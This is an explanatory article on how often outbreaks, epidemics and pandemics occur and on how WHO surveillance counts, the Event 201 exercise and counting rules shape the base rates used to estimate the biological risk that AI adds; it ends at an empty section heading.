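# How often outbreaks with pandemic potential occur, and how such rates are used to judge the biological risk added by AI

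## What has to be fixed before anyone can say how often such events occur?

Outbreaks of infectious disease are common. Most stay small, some grow into epidemics that strain a whole country, and occasionally one spreads across continents and becomes a pandemic. Health ministries and insurers have long wanted to know how often each of these happens. More recently, people have also begun using these rates in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). An AI model that helps scientists with biology might also help someone cause an epidemic, and nobody can say how much risk that adds without some idea of the existing risk.

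The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, tracks about 200 epidemic events a year. Pandemics occur a few times a century, and no well-documented deliberate attack has set off a large epidemic. All three statements appear in arguments about the biological risk added by AI, and all three are true. They look contradictory only if they are read as describing the same kind of event.

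These claims don't contradict each other, because they cover different events. The figure of 200 counts entries in a surveillance record, whatever became of the outbreak. The pandemic figure counts only the few outbreaks that spread across much of the world. The statement about attacks covers a single cause, and only large outbreaks. *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present*, a review of one bacterial disease, repeats reports that Japan's Unit 731 released the disease over populated parts of China in the Second World War and caused local outbreaks. If those reports are right, deliberate attacks have caused outbreaks, but not large ones.

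### Outbreak, epidemic, pandemic

An outbreak means more cases of a disease than expected in one place and period, whatever size it eventually reaches. *Outbreak and Case Definitions*, from the US public health agency CDC, gives a similar definition but adds that the comparison also needs a defined group of people. Where the expected number is zero, one case is enough. *How is an outbreak triggered?*, part of a FutureLearn online course, gives the example of Ebola, for which a single confirmed case always counts as an outbreak. Influenza outbreaks are much harder to identify, because cases always peak in the northern winter and showing that this year's peak is abnormal takes statistical work.

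The glossary of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) defines an epidemic as an increase in cases, often sudden, above what is normal for a population and area, which is nearly the same as the definition of an outbreak. A lecturer at the University of Washington tells students that there is no formal difference between the two terms, and that people tend to say "outbreak" when the area is small or the period short.

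An "epidemic event" is one entry in a surveillance record of an outbreak that WHO tracked, and many of these outbreaks stay small. The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report health threats to WHO, use the still broader term "event", which does not require anybody to be ill. In the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), which amended the treaty, an event can be "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease".

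A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads across many countries and several continents. Neither the CDC nor WHO specifies how many countries or people must be affected, according to WTOP's *Epidemic vs. Pandemic vs. Endemic* (2026). This vagueness had consequences in 2009, when WHO declared an influenza pandemic using criteria about incidence and spread but not severity. Some governments then mounted an intensive response to a virus that caused fewer deaths a year than a typical seasonal strain, and a dispute followed over whether the declaration had been appropriate.

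That episode appears in *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments* (2021), in which Singer, Thompson and Bonsall also measured how much the definition matters. They modelled ten regions with 1,000 susceptible people in each, put one infectious person in one region, and calculated the chance of a pandemic under different thresholds, from epidemics in two regions to epidemics in all ten. In their standard case, each infected person initially infects two others on average, and the infection has about a 50% chance of taking off rather than dying out by luck early on. When every region had direct links to every other and people travelled a lot, an infection that took off reached every region, so the probability of a pandemic was near 50% under any definition. With little travel, or when all journeys had to pass through one central region, the two-region and ten-region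 definitions gave markedly different probabilities for the same pathogen.

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations created a legal category called a "pandemic emergency". They entered into force on 19 September 2025, according to Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*. An event qualifies if it spreads widely, overstretches health systems and causes serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so, and if it also requires coordinated international action. WHO could therefore properly declare a pandemic emergency that never becomes a pandemic, so counting declarations is not the same as counting pandemics.

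Saying that a pathogen or an outbreak has pandemic potential is also a forecast, that it could spread widely between people if nobody contained it. Once health workers have stopped an outbreak, nobody can check whether it could have spread that widely. The number of outbreaks with pandemic potential must lie between the 200 epidemic events a year and the few pandemics a century, and it depends a good deal on who is judging.

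### Four choices behind any rate

A base rate is the average number of times per year that a defined kind of event appears in a defined record. Calculating one requires choosing what counts as an event, how severe it has to be, which years to include, and whose detection system to rely on.

Estimates of how often outbreaks occur can depend heavily on what is counted. WHO publishes repeated reports on long emergencies in its public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News, so the yearly total ranged from 38 reports in 2021 to 206 in 2014, according to *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*. The low point fell in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of disease. Counts of outbreaks also disagree. *Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* counts 3,013 outbreak events, or about 108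 a year, while *Operational research in infectious disease outbreak response* counts 412 from January 2012 to October 2024, or about 32 a year. The different periods can hardly explain a threefold gap. The larger total includes 342 events for Ebola alone, which suggests that repeated reports on one outbreak were counted as separate events.

The choice of severity threshold can change a rate even more. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, used a record of influenza pandemics going back to the 1700s. Six killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, and the 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. A threshold of 0.03% therefore gives seven pandemics in about three centuries, while one of 1% gives a single pandemic. To avoid picking one threshold, they use what insurers call an exceedance probability function, which gives, for each level of severity, the annual probability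 of a worse pandemic.

With events this rare, the choice of years can decide the result. No influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918 began between 1919 and 2018, but starting the period one year earlier raises the count to one. A longer period reduces this problem but includes years when conditions were very different. In the model of Singer and colleagues, the chance of a pandemic rose with travel between regions under every definition, which is a reason to doubt that eighteenth-century data are a good guide to the rate today.

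The count also depends on detection. The International Health Regulations require a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a serious event, but a country can only assess events it has detected. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reported that in 2018 only a third of countries had the capacities the Regulations require. A count may rise over the years because outbreaks have become more frequent or because more laboratories are looking for them.

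### From a yearly rate to a probability

A rate is a number of events per year. An annual probability is the chance of at least one event in a given year, so unlike a rate it has an upper limit, 100%. WHO's epidemic events occur at a rate of about 200 a year, and their annual probability is almost 100%. For rare events the two figures are nearly equal (a rate of 0.01 a year gives an annual probability of 0.995%), and people tend to use them interchangeably. Insurers often quote the return time instead, which is one divided by the annual probability, so a 1% chance each year corresponds to a return time of 100 years.

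Getting from a yearly rate to the chance over a longer period takes two assumptions. The rate stays constant, and events are independent, meaning that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. Now cut the period into many short slices. The chance of getting through all of them without an event is the product of the chances for each slice, and as the slices shrink this product approaches exp(−rate × years), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

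P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Experts have forecast the risk of a human-caused epidemic (one that begins with an accident or a deliberate release) at 0.3% a year without more capable AI and 1.5% a year with it. At 0.3%, the rate is 0.003 a year, so the probability of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − exp(−0.03), or about 3%. At 1.5%, it is 1 − exp(−0.15), or about 14%. Multiplying 1.5% by ten gives 15%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two epidemics twice. Over a century, multiplying gives an impossible 150%, while the formula gives 78%.

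Neither assumption is quite true of epidemics. A severe epidemic may lead governments to prepare better, which lowers the rate for a while, and a successful attack might inspire imitators. If the rate changes in a known way, the formula can use the sum of the yearly rates. For example, five years at 0.3% followed by five at 1.5% sum to 0.09, which gives about a 9% chance of at least one event over the ten years. Unmeasured changes are harder to handle, because a rate estimated from past events may describe conditions that no longer exist.

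*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. If the true rate were 6% a year, the formula gives only about a 5% chance of fifty years without an event, so rates above that look implausible after such a period. The chance is 47% at 1.5% a year and 86% at 0.3%, so fifty years without an event would do little to distinguish between those two rates.

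### Which past cases belong together

A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Choosing one is difficult because some cases are hard to classify. If a laboratory worker catches an infection at work and passes it on to three people, but it spreads no further, it is unclear whether the case belongs with natural outbreaks, with accidents, or with neither.

Whether to count an outbreak that began with an accident depends on what the rate is for. A count of all outbreaks should clearly include it, which is consistent with the Regulations' definition of disease "irrespective of origin or source". An estimate of spillover, the passage of a pathogen from an animal to a person, should exclude it because no animal infected anybody. A study of how far an infection spreads once a person has it can include the outbreak alongside natural ones of the same disease, because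 the pathogen behaves the same way wherever the first patient caught it. Some classifications have no category for accidents. For example, a map that the Board reprinted from a US government agency sorts diseases into newly emerging, re-emerging and "deliberately emerging".

An accident that infects a few people and spreads no further is not an epidemic, and counting it as one can badly distort the estimated rate of human-caused epidemics. Suppose records showed twenty such accidents in fifty years. Small accidental outbreaks would then have a rate of 0.4 a year, but there would be no recorded accidental epidemics. An analyst who used 0.4 as the rate of accidental epidemics would predict one every two and a half years. Discarding the twenty cases would also be a mistake, because they show how many times an epidemic could have started and did not. It is better to keep them and estimate how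 often accidents infect people separately from how often those infections grow into epidemics.

### Baseline and added risk

A base rate describes the past, while a baseline is the level of risk someone assumes for a world without the technology being judged. A baseline may rest on a base rate, expert opinion, or both. Murray and colleagues, who work on AI risk at SaferAI, define it as the risk when attackers make no or negligible use of large language models, the AI behind chatbots. Added risk, which they call marginal risk, is the risk with the technology minus the baseline. This differs from uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it, because someone may get much better at one task and still fail at the next.

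Added risk can be put as a ratio or as a difference, and the two can leave very different impressions. The numbers here are invented:

| Baseline, per year | With the technology | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.25% | 5 times | 1 percentage point |
| 0.0025% | 0.0125% | 5 times | 0.01 percentage points |
| 20% | 21% | 1.05 times | 1 percentage point |

A headline could accurately describe the change in the top row as "five times the risk", which sounds alarming, or as "about one percentage point", which sounds trivial.

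The increase in expected harm depends on the absolute difference in risk. If the event would kill a million people, an extra percentage point of risk a year means 10,000 more expected deaths a year, whether the risk started at 0.25% or at 20%. In the middle row, the same fivefold increase adds only 100. Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, most of them without such an event. Fan and colleagues estimate about 720,000 expected deaths a year from influenza pandemics, most of them from rare, extreme events.

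An advantage of ratios is that they can be correct even when the baseline is wrong. Suppose an analyst has good evidence that a technology multiplies a risk by five, but has set the baseline ten times too high. The ratio is still five, but the added risk and any estimate of deaths calculated from it are ten times too high.

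## Where does the figure of about 200 epidemic events a year come from?

The figure of about 200 epidemic events a year gave Event 201, a well-known pandemic exercise, its name. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran the exercise in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. It was a tabletop exercise, in which officials and experts talk through an invented crisis. The center's web page for the exercise, *Event 201*, gives the number of epidemic events as "approximately 200 events annually" and explains that a severe pandemic would be the next one, Event 201. The name does not mean that one event in 201 becomes a severe pandemic. At that rate, there would be roughly one severe pandemic a year.

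The Center cites no source next to the number. A month earlier, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* had reported that WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events in 172 countries between 2011 and 2018, or about 185 a year. The report's endnote cites only unpublished data from WHO's Health Emergencies Programme, dated July 2019, so readers cannot check which diseases the total includes or what counted as one event.

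### An earlier count that WHO did publish

The World Health Organization (WHO) had published a similar count the year before, in a handbook for its country representatives. The handbook, *Managing epidemics* (2018), lists 1,307 epidemic events in 172 countries from 2011 to 2017, or about 187 a year. The data run to 12 January 2018, when the figures for 2017 were still incomplete.

The Board's total of 1,483 is probably this series' total of 1,307 with one more year added. The difference of 176 events, which would cover 2018 and any late additions to 2017, is within the range of WHO's earlier yearly totals (164 to 213). Both counts also cover 172 countries. But the Board does not cite the handbook, and its unpublished data may follow a different counting rule.

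No known document connects Event 201's figure to either count, though the organisations were close. A team at the Center wrote a background paper on respiratory pandemics for the Board (Nuzzo, Mullen and colleagues, 2019). Two Board members, Chris Elias of the Gates Foundation and George Gao of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, were also players in Event 201. The organisers could easily have seen the Board's number and rounded 185 up to 200, but they could also have asked WHO directly or used some other count. The handbook's 187 is the better choice for anyone who needs a figure with a definition.

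The Center also says the number of events is growing, but the handbook gives little support for a steady rise over those seven years. The first year, 2011, had at least 176 events, and a later year had 164.

### What counts as one event

WHO counted each disease once per country per year, however many outbreaks it caused there, and included imported cases as well as local spread. A single infected traveller could therefore add an event. For example, travellers carried yellow fever from Angola to China, which counts as an event for China under this rule even though the virus never went on to circulate in mosquitoes there.

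The 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in South Korea also counts as only one event, the same as the imported cases in China, though it was much more serious. A man returning from the Middle East brought the disease into the country, and the outbreak caused 186 cases and 36 deaths and cost about $8 billion.

The rule can also turn one epidemic into many events. Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, caused a series of epidemics in almost 70 countries from 2015 onwards. Each country counted as a separate event for every year it had cases. The handbook lists 137 Zika events, but an epidemiologist could reasonably count most of them as one epidemic.

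People who repeat the numbers tend to leave out these details. GZERO Media's *Graphic Truth* described the Board's 1,483 epidemic events as diseases that spread quickly to a large number of people, although the handbook's rule sets no minimum number of cases. Panorama Global's *Let’s Not Wait for the Real Event 201 to Prepare for an Outbreak*, a commentary on the exercise, turned the epidemic events into "200 outbreaks every year". The actual number of outbreaks could be higher, because one event can cover several outbreaks within a country, or lower, because an outbreak that crosses borders can count as several events.

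### Which diseases fill the count

Cholera alone accounts for 308 of the 1,307 events, nearly a quarter. Grouping the handbook's figures by how the diseases mainly spread gives this picture:

| Diseases | Events, 2011–2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera, shigellosis and typhoid fever (contaminated water and food) | 496 | 38% |
| Zika, chikungunya, West Nile fever and yellow fever (mosquitoes) | 380 | 29% |
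| Meningitis (close contact between people) | 137 | 10% |
| MERS and influenza A strains from animals | 108 | 8% |
| All others | 186 | 14% |

About two-thirds of the events come from diseases that need dirty water, contaminated food or mosquitoes to spread. Clean water and working sewers largely stop cholera and typhoid fever, so a traveller who brings cholera to a city with good water and sewer systems is unlikely to start an epidemic. Cholera caused pandemics in the nineteenth century, and it still causes very large epidemics where water systems have broken down, as in Yemen. Its pandemic potential is therefore limited, and depends more on water and sewer systems than on the bacterium itself.

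Mosquito-borne diseases can become established only where a suitable mosquito lives. West Nile fever is limited further because infected people rarely carry enough virus in their blood to infect a mosquito that bites them. Zika is harder to classify because the mosquito that carries it is common across most of the tropics, and the virus reached so many countries that a loose definition of a pandemic would include it.

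MERS and the animal influenza strains make up 8% of the total, or about 15 events a year. They resemble the early stage of a respiratory pandemic more closely than anything else in the table, because they infect the lungs and few people are immune to them. But most people infected in those years caught the virus from an animal or in a hospital, and the chains of infection died out. The figure of 15 a year is a poor estimate of the rate of outbreaks with pandemic potential, because some of these events involved only a handful of patients and some diseases in the last row can also spread between people.

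The choice of diseases is fairly arbitrary. WHO's list leaves out polio, measles, dengue, malaria and ordinary seasonal influenza, but includes nodding syndrome, a childhood illness of unknown cause that involves seizures. A list of named diseases also omits any new disease until somebody adds it, which is a serious gap if the list is used to judge how often something like COVID-19 might appear.

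### A recount with a different rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) counted again for the second edition of its handbook, *Managing epidemics* (2023). The yearly totals range from 115 to 358 and add up to 2,377 events from 2011 to 2021, or about 216 a year. WHO now defined an event as an outbreak reported to it, and merged reports that belonged together in time and place, so a country could have two separate cholera events in the same year.

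The number is less reliable than it looks from the two averages, which are both close to 200. For the seven years that both editions cover, the first has 308 cholera events and the second has 109. For 2014 alone, the figures are 37 and 1. Part of the gap may come from the sources, because the first edition used media reports as well as reports to WHO. The second edition also excludes acute watery diarrhoea, the main symptom of cholera, from its cholera figures. Neither edition fully explains the gap.

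The second count includes far fewer cholera events, and its average stays near 200 a year only because WHO counted many more diseases. The handbook's table of 17 selected diseases, which now includes measles, dengue, malaria and polio, covers 925 of the 2,377 events. The two averages are therefore similar partly by coincidence, because the counts cover quite different mixes of diseases.

The figure of about 200 a year is best read as a rough measure of how much outbreak news reaches WHO. It is good enough evidence that health agencies are constantly dealing with outbreaks. But dividing the number of pandemics by it gives a poor estimate of the chance that an outbreak becomes a pandemic, because the result depends on whether WHO merged its cholera reports.

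### What the exercise invented

Event 201 took its rate of epidemic events from surveillance, either directly or through another source, but the organisers invented the crisis used in the exercise. For three and a half hours, 15 leaders from business, government and public health watched pre-recorded news broadcasts, listened to staff briefings and discussed how to respond to a fictional coronavirus.

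*Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) describes how the virus spreads in the scenario. The model starts after an animal virus has passed to people in a large South American city. It then places between one and four infected travellers in each of 300 of the world's largest cities, adding cities faster as the epidemic grows. Within each city, differential equations move people from one stage of infection to the next until they recover or die. Rivers chose a basic reproduction number of 1.7, so each infected person at first infects 1.7 others on average. The number ranges from 1.1 to 2.6 in individual cities. Half of infected people become severely ill and about 14% of those die, so the virus kills about 7% of everyone it infects.

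The scenario reached 65 million deaths. At 1.7 new infections per case, twenty rounds of infection turn one case into about 40,000 new ones, if nearly everyone is still susceptible and nobody changes their behaviour. As Rivers points out, people in real outbreaks do change their behaviour, which tends to slow the spread, and the model leaves this out. But the organisers reported only severe cases in the modelled cities, so the published numbers were lower than the model's full total.

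That death toll applies only if such a pandemic happens. Working out how often one would happen takes a separate calculation:

pandemics per year = outbreaks of such a virus per year × chance that an outbreak escapes control

The model starts after an outbreak has begun and control has failed, so it doesn't estimate either quantity on the right-hand side. Rivers drew the values for each city at random, so running the model a thousand times would produce a thousand different death tolls. Their spread would show how uncertain the damage is once a pandemic is under way, but not how likely a pandemic is.

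In Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model*, Eric Toner, who led the exercise, calls the model "relatively crude" and says its only purpose was to start a discussion.

The organisers made two general claims about pandemics that sound like statements of likelihood. They wrote that experts agree it is "only a matter of time" before an epidemic becomes global. That is true of any event with a constant annual probability above zero, whether 10% or 0.01%, so the claim doesn't help to estimate that probability. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also put the average annual economic loss from pandemics at 0.7% of the world's output, or $570 billion, citing recent economic studies. This figure combines the probability of pandemics with the damage they cause, so frequent moderate pandemics and rare severe ones can produce the same average.

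### Other exercises

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's overview, *Tabletop Exercises*, describes the scenarios and inputs of the Center's exercises as fictional. These include Clade X, a one-day exercise held in Washington on 15 May 2018, in which people prominent in national security or epidemic response played ten US government leaders at imaginary National Security Council meetings. According to the Center, the purpose was to illustrate the decisions needed to prevent a pandemic or reduce its consequences. Clade X therefore concentrated on choices inside one government, while Event 201 was mostly about cooperation between governments and companies.

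WHO was a partner in Catastrophic Contagion, an exercise held in Brussels on 23 October 2022. The outbreak in its scenario was invented, so it is not surveillance data, though a reader might give it more weight because WHO took part.

In 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, ran an exercise in Munich with a scenario related to AI. The choice of scenario is evidence of what the organisers thought worth rehearsing, but it cannot show that AI has made a biological attack more likely, just as Event 201 could not show how often coronaviruses cause pandemics. Any probability in an exercise's materials has to come from another source, such as a survey of experts or a risk model, and is only as reliable as that source.

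### What exercises are good for, and how they can mislead

Exercises are much better at revealing what might go wrong. Event 201 opened with a meeting of a "Pandemic Emergency Board", and Panorama Global noted that no such body existed. Within half an hour, the discussion had exposed further problems, including how to share out scarce medical supplies and pay to keep supply chains open. Nautilus later credited the organisers with foreseeing the overwhelmed health facilities, broken supply lines and economic collapse of the COVID-19 pandemic.

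Counting past outbreaks would be a poor way to find such problems, particularly for events with few precedents. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board wanted the United Nations to run at least two system-wide exercises by September 2020, including one on the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen. Responders have no large epidemic of that kind to learn from, so they have to rehearse with an invented one. Risk modelers might also learn from an exercise that they have left out a step, such as governments withholding information because they suspect an attack. They would still need other evidence to estimate the probability of that step.

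It is less clear how many of the problems that exercises uncover are new. Panorama Global adds that panels and commissions had repeatedly raised the same questions before Event 201. Toner told Contagion, in *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, that the exercises are "primarily educational tools", meant to show leaders that a severe pandemic can disrupt a country as much as a national security crisis. If he is right, their main value is getting powerful people to take known problems seriously.

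The vividness that makes an exercise persuasive may also make its scenario seem more likely than it is. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the "availability heuristic". But adding detail to a scenario should lower the estimate of its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a severe pandemic in the next ten years is 20%, that coronaviruses would cause a quarter of such pandemics, and that a fifth of those would begin in South America. The chance of a severe coronavirus pandemic that begins in South America is then 1%, a twentieth of the chance of any severe pandemic. Someone who has just spent a morning watching news reports about the South American outbreak may well still find it more believable than a severe pandemic of any kind.

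The reaction to Event 201 involved a related mistake. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* recounts that some people concluded the organisers had predicted COVID-19 because it appeared within months of the exercise. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had made no prediction and that the exercise's inputs did not resemble the new virus. The timing also looks less remarkable when the Center's earlier exercises are considered. No pandemic followed within months of Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm or Clade X, and few people had any reason to remember that.

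This is only weak evidence that exercises inflate people's estimates, because mistaking a scenario for a forecast after the event is different from overrating the risk beforehand. Organisers could test this directly and cheaply by asking players for an annual probability before and after the exercise, and putting the same questions to a second group that had read only a dry summary of the same facts.

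## How do surveillance systems count outbreaks, and what do they miss?

An outbreak enters WHO's records only if somebody notices it and the news reaches WHO. WHO's staff scan raw signals, which are pieces of information that might point to a health threat, and most turn out to be false alarms. In the week of 15 to 21 June 2026, they scanned about 666,000 signals and verified four new events, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026).

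### From a signal to an emergency

Screening removes nearly all signals. Of the 666,000 that June week, 36 met WHO's thresholds for closer assessment. Three of those were updates or duplicates, and staff escalated 23 for action. WHO's totals cover more than outbreaks because it watches for every kind of health hazard. The signals staff assessed included cholera and a "not yet diagnosed disease" in Africa, as well as an earthquake, a missing radioactive source and a mass death of seals from avian influenza.

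If a signal comes from an unofficial source, WHO asks the country's government to confirm it. Each country has an office, the National Focal Point, that WHO must be able to reach at all times. In 2020 WHO sent requests about 42 events to countries in the Americas. It got an answer within 24 hours for 26 of them and no answer for four (WHO, 2022). In 2018 only 39% of the answers from the Americas came within a day (WHO, 2020). The urgency of COVID-19 probably led countries to answer faster.

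WHO staff record the event in an internal database, the Event Management System, when a government notifies them or when they send it a request, so the database includes false alarms. They also enter events for which a country wants help and events that might damage WHO's reputation. Each entry eventually gets a label. "Substantiated" means that WHO confirmed a hazard or found more cases than normal. "No outbreak" means that the numbers were within normal limits. "Discarded" means that WHO expects no international risk, and "unverifiable" means that the government never supplied the information.

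According to WHO's *Alert and response*, every verified event gets an initial risk assessment, and those that might need WHO's help on the ground can get a longer one. WHO can then post the event on a secure website for governments, publish it in Disease Outbreak News, or both. For the most serious events, the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, normally after a committee of outside experts has met.

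No single year has published figures for every stage, so this table combines several periods. The first four rows are totals from four weekly issues of the *Weekly Epidemiological Record*, multiplied by 13 to estimate a full year. The issues are the June issue and those for 29 June to 5 July, 10 to 16 August and 17 to 23 August.

| Stage | Yearly volume | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals scanned | about 33 million | four weeks in mid-2026 |
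| Signals assessed and categorised | about 1,300 | four weeks in mid-2026 |
| Signals escalated | about 860 | four weeks in mid-2026 |
| New events verified | about 130 | four weeks in mid-2026 |
| Entries in the Event Management System | 471 | 2020 |
| Entries substantiated | 440 | 2020 |
| New postings on the secure website | 118 | 2020 |
| Disease Outbreak News reports | 69 | 2020 |
| International emergencies declared | about 0.5 | June 2007 to December 2026 |

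The database has 471 entries but there were only 130 verified events, which looks odd because the process is supposed to narrow the count. COVID-19 increased the 2020 total, and the weekly figures may leave out events that governments report directly. The sample is also small, with only ten verified events in four weeks.

Counts from the early stages are hard to compare even between neighbouring years. WHO slides from about May 2025 give 60,000 signals scanned and 35 new events verified a month. That is more than forty times as many signals as the year before, but over two-thirds fewer verified events. These differences are much more likely to come from a change in what WHO calls a signal, and perhaps also in which verified events it includes, than from real changes of this size.

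### One pandemic, 241 events

Outbreak totals depend heavily on the counting rule. COVID-19 was one pandemic, but it accounted for 241 of the 440 substantiated events in 2020. WHO recorded it separately in 218 countries and territories, and some offices added entries for new variants or for an inflammatory syndrome in children. It also led to about 80 new postings on the secure website and eight reports in Disease Outbreak News.

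Excluding COVID-19, the database has 199 substantiated events for 2020, compared with 341 for all causes in 2018. Lockdowns and travel bans may well have suppressed other diseases, but health ministries also had little time to look for them. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed to the drop.

WHO recorded 7,321 events from 2001 to 2020 and substantiated 5,013 of them, or 68%. Of the substantiated events, 4,018 were infectious, an average of about 201 a year, or about 193 if 2020 is left out. This average is close to the 185 epidemic events a year behind the popular figure of "about 200", but it gives that figure only limited support, because both counts come from WHO and probably rest on many of the same reports.

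The share of events that WHO substantiates is a poor measure of how reliable reports are. It was 84% in the African region, 69% in the European region and 57% in the Americas. African reports are not necessarily more accurate, because WHO's African office doesn't record all of its requests for verification and is less likely to record those that turn out to be false, which raises its share. The global share also rose from 70% in 2018 to 93% in 2020, mostly because COVID-19 was already known to be real and didn't need to be verified.

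The next table puts the main counts side by side. It includes the two outbreak datasets whose yearly rates differ threefold.

| Record | Unit counted | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event Management System, all entries | Possible health threat of any kind | 2001–2020 | 7,321 | 366 |
| Event Management System, substantiated | Confirmed threat of any kind | 2001–2020 | 5,013 | 251 |
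| Event Management System, substantiated and infectious | Confirmed infectious threat | 2001–2020 | 4,018 | 201 |
| Disease Outbreak News | Public report, including updates | 2014 (high) and 2021 (low) | 206 and 38 | 206 and 38 |
| *Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks* | Outbreak event, probably including repeats | 1996–2023 | 3,013 | 108 |
| *Operational research in infectious disease outbreak response* | Outbreak | January 2012–October 2024 | 412 | 32 |
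| African regional study | Epidemic, disaster or other emergency in WHO's African region | 2016–2018 | over 260 | at least 87 |
| International emergencies | Formal declaration by WHO | June 2007–December 2026 | 9 | 0.46 |

*Spatial and temporal distribution of infectious disease epidemics* (Talisuna, Okiro and colleagues, 2020), the African regional study, merged WHO's own publications with three other databases and checked the entries against each other. Unlike WHO's first handbook, it counted an epidemic that ran from one year into the next only once. It still found at least 87 events a year in one region, more than twice the worldwide rate in the smaller dataset of outbreaks, partly because it included disasters and humanitarian crises.

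Their yearly figures also rose, from 58 in 2016 to more than 100 in both 2017 and 2018. One of their main sources, a weekly bulletin from WHO's African office, began only in March 2017. At least some of the rise must be due to this extra source, but the totals don't show how much.

### Nine international emergencies

WHO gained the power to declare international emergencies in June 2007, when the current International Health Regulations took effect. By December 2026 it had declared nine, or about one every two years. They were for pandemic influenza in April 2009, polio in May 2014, Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, Zika in February 2016, Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in July 2019, COVID-19 in January 2020, mpox (a viral disease related to smallpox) in July 2022 and again in August 2024, and Ebola in the DRC and Uganda in May 2026.

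This list is probably the most complete of all the records, because declarations are public. But it counts WHO's decisions, which depend on more than the size of an outbreak. WHO declined three times to declare an emergency over the Ebola epidemic that began in the eastern DRC in 2018. More than 1,400 people had died by the third refusal, in June 2019, and WHO declared an emergency a month later. It declared the 2009 influenza emergency when only three countries had cases, and never convened an emergency committee on the cholera epidemic in Haiti.

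WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains the first declaration of an international emergency since the Regulations gained a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General decided that the outbreak was an international emergency but didn't meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. He made the declaration before any committee had met, and told reporters at a WHO briefing (2026) that no Director-General had done so before. The committee agreed with both judgements two days later. In late November the emergency was still in force, and WHO had never declared a pandemic emergency. Because the higher level had existed for little more than a year, its lack of use is almost no evidence of how often WHO will use it.

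### Why outbreaks go unrecorded or get counted twice

The 2026 Ebola outbreak began well before anyone outside the affected area knew about it. When WHO declared the emergency on 17 May, laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri, the province at its centre, and 246 were suspected. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. A share that high usually means health workers are testing only the most obvious patients, and WHO took it as one sign of a much larger outbreak. By 22 June the DRC had 1,094 confirmed cases, and some districts were only then reporting people who had fallen ill in early May. WHO blamed the gaps on too few staff, poor logistics and insecurity, and said laboratory capacity was still limiting how many cases could be confirmed.

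The DRC had reported more than 12,000 Ebola cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). An outbreak this large will eventually be recorded, but a smaller one in the same province might have died out unrecorded before anybody tested a sample.

Governments also have reasons not to report outbreaks. Other countries may respond by restricting travel and trade, which can cost more than a small outbreak does. WHO advised every country against closing its borders over Ebola, partly because closures lead travellers to use unmonitored crossings. It also thanked the DRC and Uganda for their frankness.

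It is hard to measure how often governments fail to report outbreaks. They were the first source for only 34% of the events that WHO substantiated between 2001 and 2020, but factors other than concealment help explain this low share. In Africa, WHO's country offices pass on information from governments, and the database then records WHO as the first source. The period also includes more than six years before governments had National Focal Points. From 2007 onwards, the governments' share averaged 43%.

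Counting an outbreak separately in each country can inflate the total. By mid-November 2026, WHO had listed cases from the Ebola outbreak under the DRC, Uganda, France, Kenya and Nigeria. Under the counting rule in WHO's first handbook, this one outbreak would be five events. It would be nine if the rule also included Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which only treated patients who had tested positive elsewhere.

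Outbreak counts also depend on how a case is defined. Three days after the emergency began, the DRC had 51 confirmed cases and the outbreak had almost 600 suspected ones. A dataset that required laboratory confirmation would have made the outbreak look less than a tenth as large. It would also record many outbreaks as starting later and leave out any that never had a confirmed case. Countries also apply the categories differently. Uganda's health ministry reported no suspected cases, so adding up suspected cases across countries doesn't give a meaningful total.

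Publication policy can change an outbreak count without any change in disease. New postings on WHO's secure website rose by 82% between 2019 and 2020, mainly because WHO posted the first detection of COVID-19 in each country early in the pandemic. WHO had no such policy for its public reports, Disease Outbreak News, so a count based on them might show little of this increase.

Better detection can distort measures of how well countries respond. Talisuna and colleagues write that the average time needed to control an outbreak in the African region fell from 418 days in 2016 to 51 days in 2018. Faster responses probably explain some of this. But the average would have fallen even without better control if health workers had started to find many small outbreaks that would have ended quickly anyway.

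### Estimating what nobody saw

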